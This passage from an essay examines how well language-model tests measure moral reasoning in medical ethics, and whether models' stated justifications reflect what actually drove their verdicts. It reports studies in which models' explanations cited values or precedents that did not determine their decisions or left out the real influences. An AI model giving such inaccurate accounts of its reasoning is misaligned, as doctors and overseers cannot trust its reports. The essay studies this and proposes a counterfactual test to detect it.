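Good results on cases like these overstate what a model could do on a ward. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 on the moral competence of language models. In almost all of them, the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant features when they wrote the cases, work that a casuist would mostly call morphology. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

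The scenarios in Mitsuyama and colleagues' study had a median length of 18 words. An example of that length is: "A woman with a DNR order for heart failure chokes on her lunch, and then her heart stops." Nearly every fact in that sentence matters, and the word "chokes" makes the difficulty easy to spot. In her actual record, the order might be one scanned page out of two hundred, most of the rest being blood pressures and menu choices. The reason for the order might be in a letter from another clinic, and a night nurse might have noted that the patient once asked what would happen if she choked. A model that answers the short version correctly might never connect the nurse's note with the order.

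Snoswell and colleagues call this ability to pick out what matters moral sensitivity. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave a model a raw stream of information to search for moral features, and only three tested whether a model could recognize when it needed more information before judging. Most used fixed sets of cases, which may be in the training data of newer models. A model trained on the commentaries on the Miami tattoo can repeat the consultants' advice without reasoning about the case.

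Chandak and colleagues' cases also state what the patient or surrogate wants and rule out any obvious third option. This makes answers easy to compare, but it excludes some of a casuist's most useful methods. The dialysis patient who wanted to stop because his daughter could no longer drive him needed a driver, which a choice between "stop" and "continue" leaves out. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. The cases gave the models little reason to do anything else, so a fairer test would include cases in which the right response is to ask a question.

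### Did the analogy produce the verdict?

A model might recommend withholding CPR and explain that the patient resembles the heart-failure patient in C1. This explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its recommendation. A doctor can use it to predict the model's advice for other patients who resemble the one in C1 only if that resemblance was the reason for the recommendation.

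None of the 69 papers in the survey tested whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts, and there is reason to doubt that they were. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in healthcare allocation, cites research in which models' stated moral positions differed from their later decisions. Chandak and colleagues found that models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides of a dilemma, even though the decision hardly ever varied. A model's mention of patient autonomy is therefore poor evidence that autonomy had much influence on its decision.

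*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli et al., 2025) presents a test that scores a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusion, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new situations. The open models tested varied widely and were weakest at abductive reasoning, inferring the most plausible account of what they had been told. Such a test can expose a bad argument, but a good argument doesn't show how the model reached its verdict. The model could have reached it in some other way and then produced the argument to support it, much as Pascal accused confessors of finding respectable reasons for what their donors wanted.

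Changing the precedent and checking whether the verdict changes provides more direct evidence. Yao and colleagues' experiment does this, although they designed it for another purpose. DeepSeek's stated reason for approving the refund for the game was that the loss of the cooperative mode was a valid ground, "as in similar past cases". The reference to past cases was partly accurate, since changing their recorded decisions had changed the verdict. But the customer had made the same complaint when the model denied his request, so the complaint alone can't explain the approval. The explanation also omitted the differences that made the past claims weaker.

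Other influences would be harder to spot in a model's explanation. Precedents in which a strong claim was correctly approved lowered approval from 55.1% to 44.1% on average. If a model approved a request and cited one of these precedents in support, its explanation would rely on a case that had probably made approval less likely.

A hospital could run the same kind of test before trusting an analogy. Suppose a model recommends withholding CPR from the woman who choked and cites C1. The staff run the case 20 times with C1 in the prompt and 20 times without it. If the model recommends withholding CPR 18 times with C1 and 4 times without it, the precedent made a large difference, and the doctor can ask whether it should have. If the counts are 18 and 17, C1 had little effect on the recommendation, and she needs to find out what in the notes led to it. An ethics committee would never hear the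 same case 40 times, so in this respect a model's reasons are easier to check than a person's.
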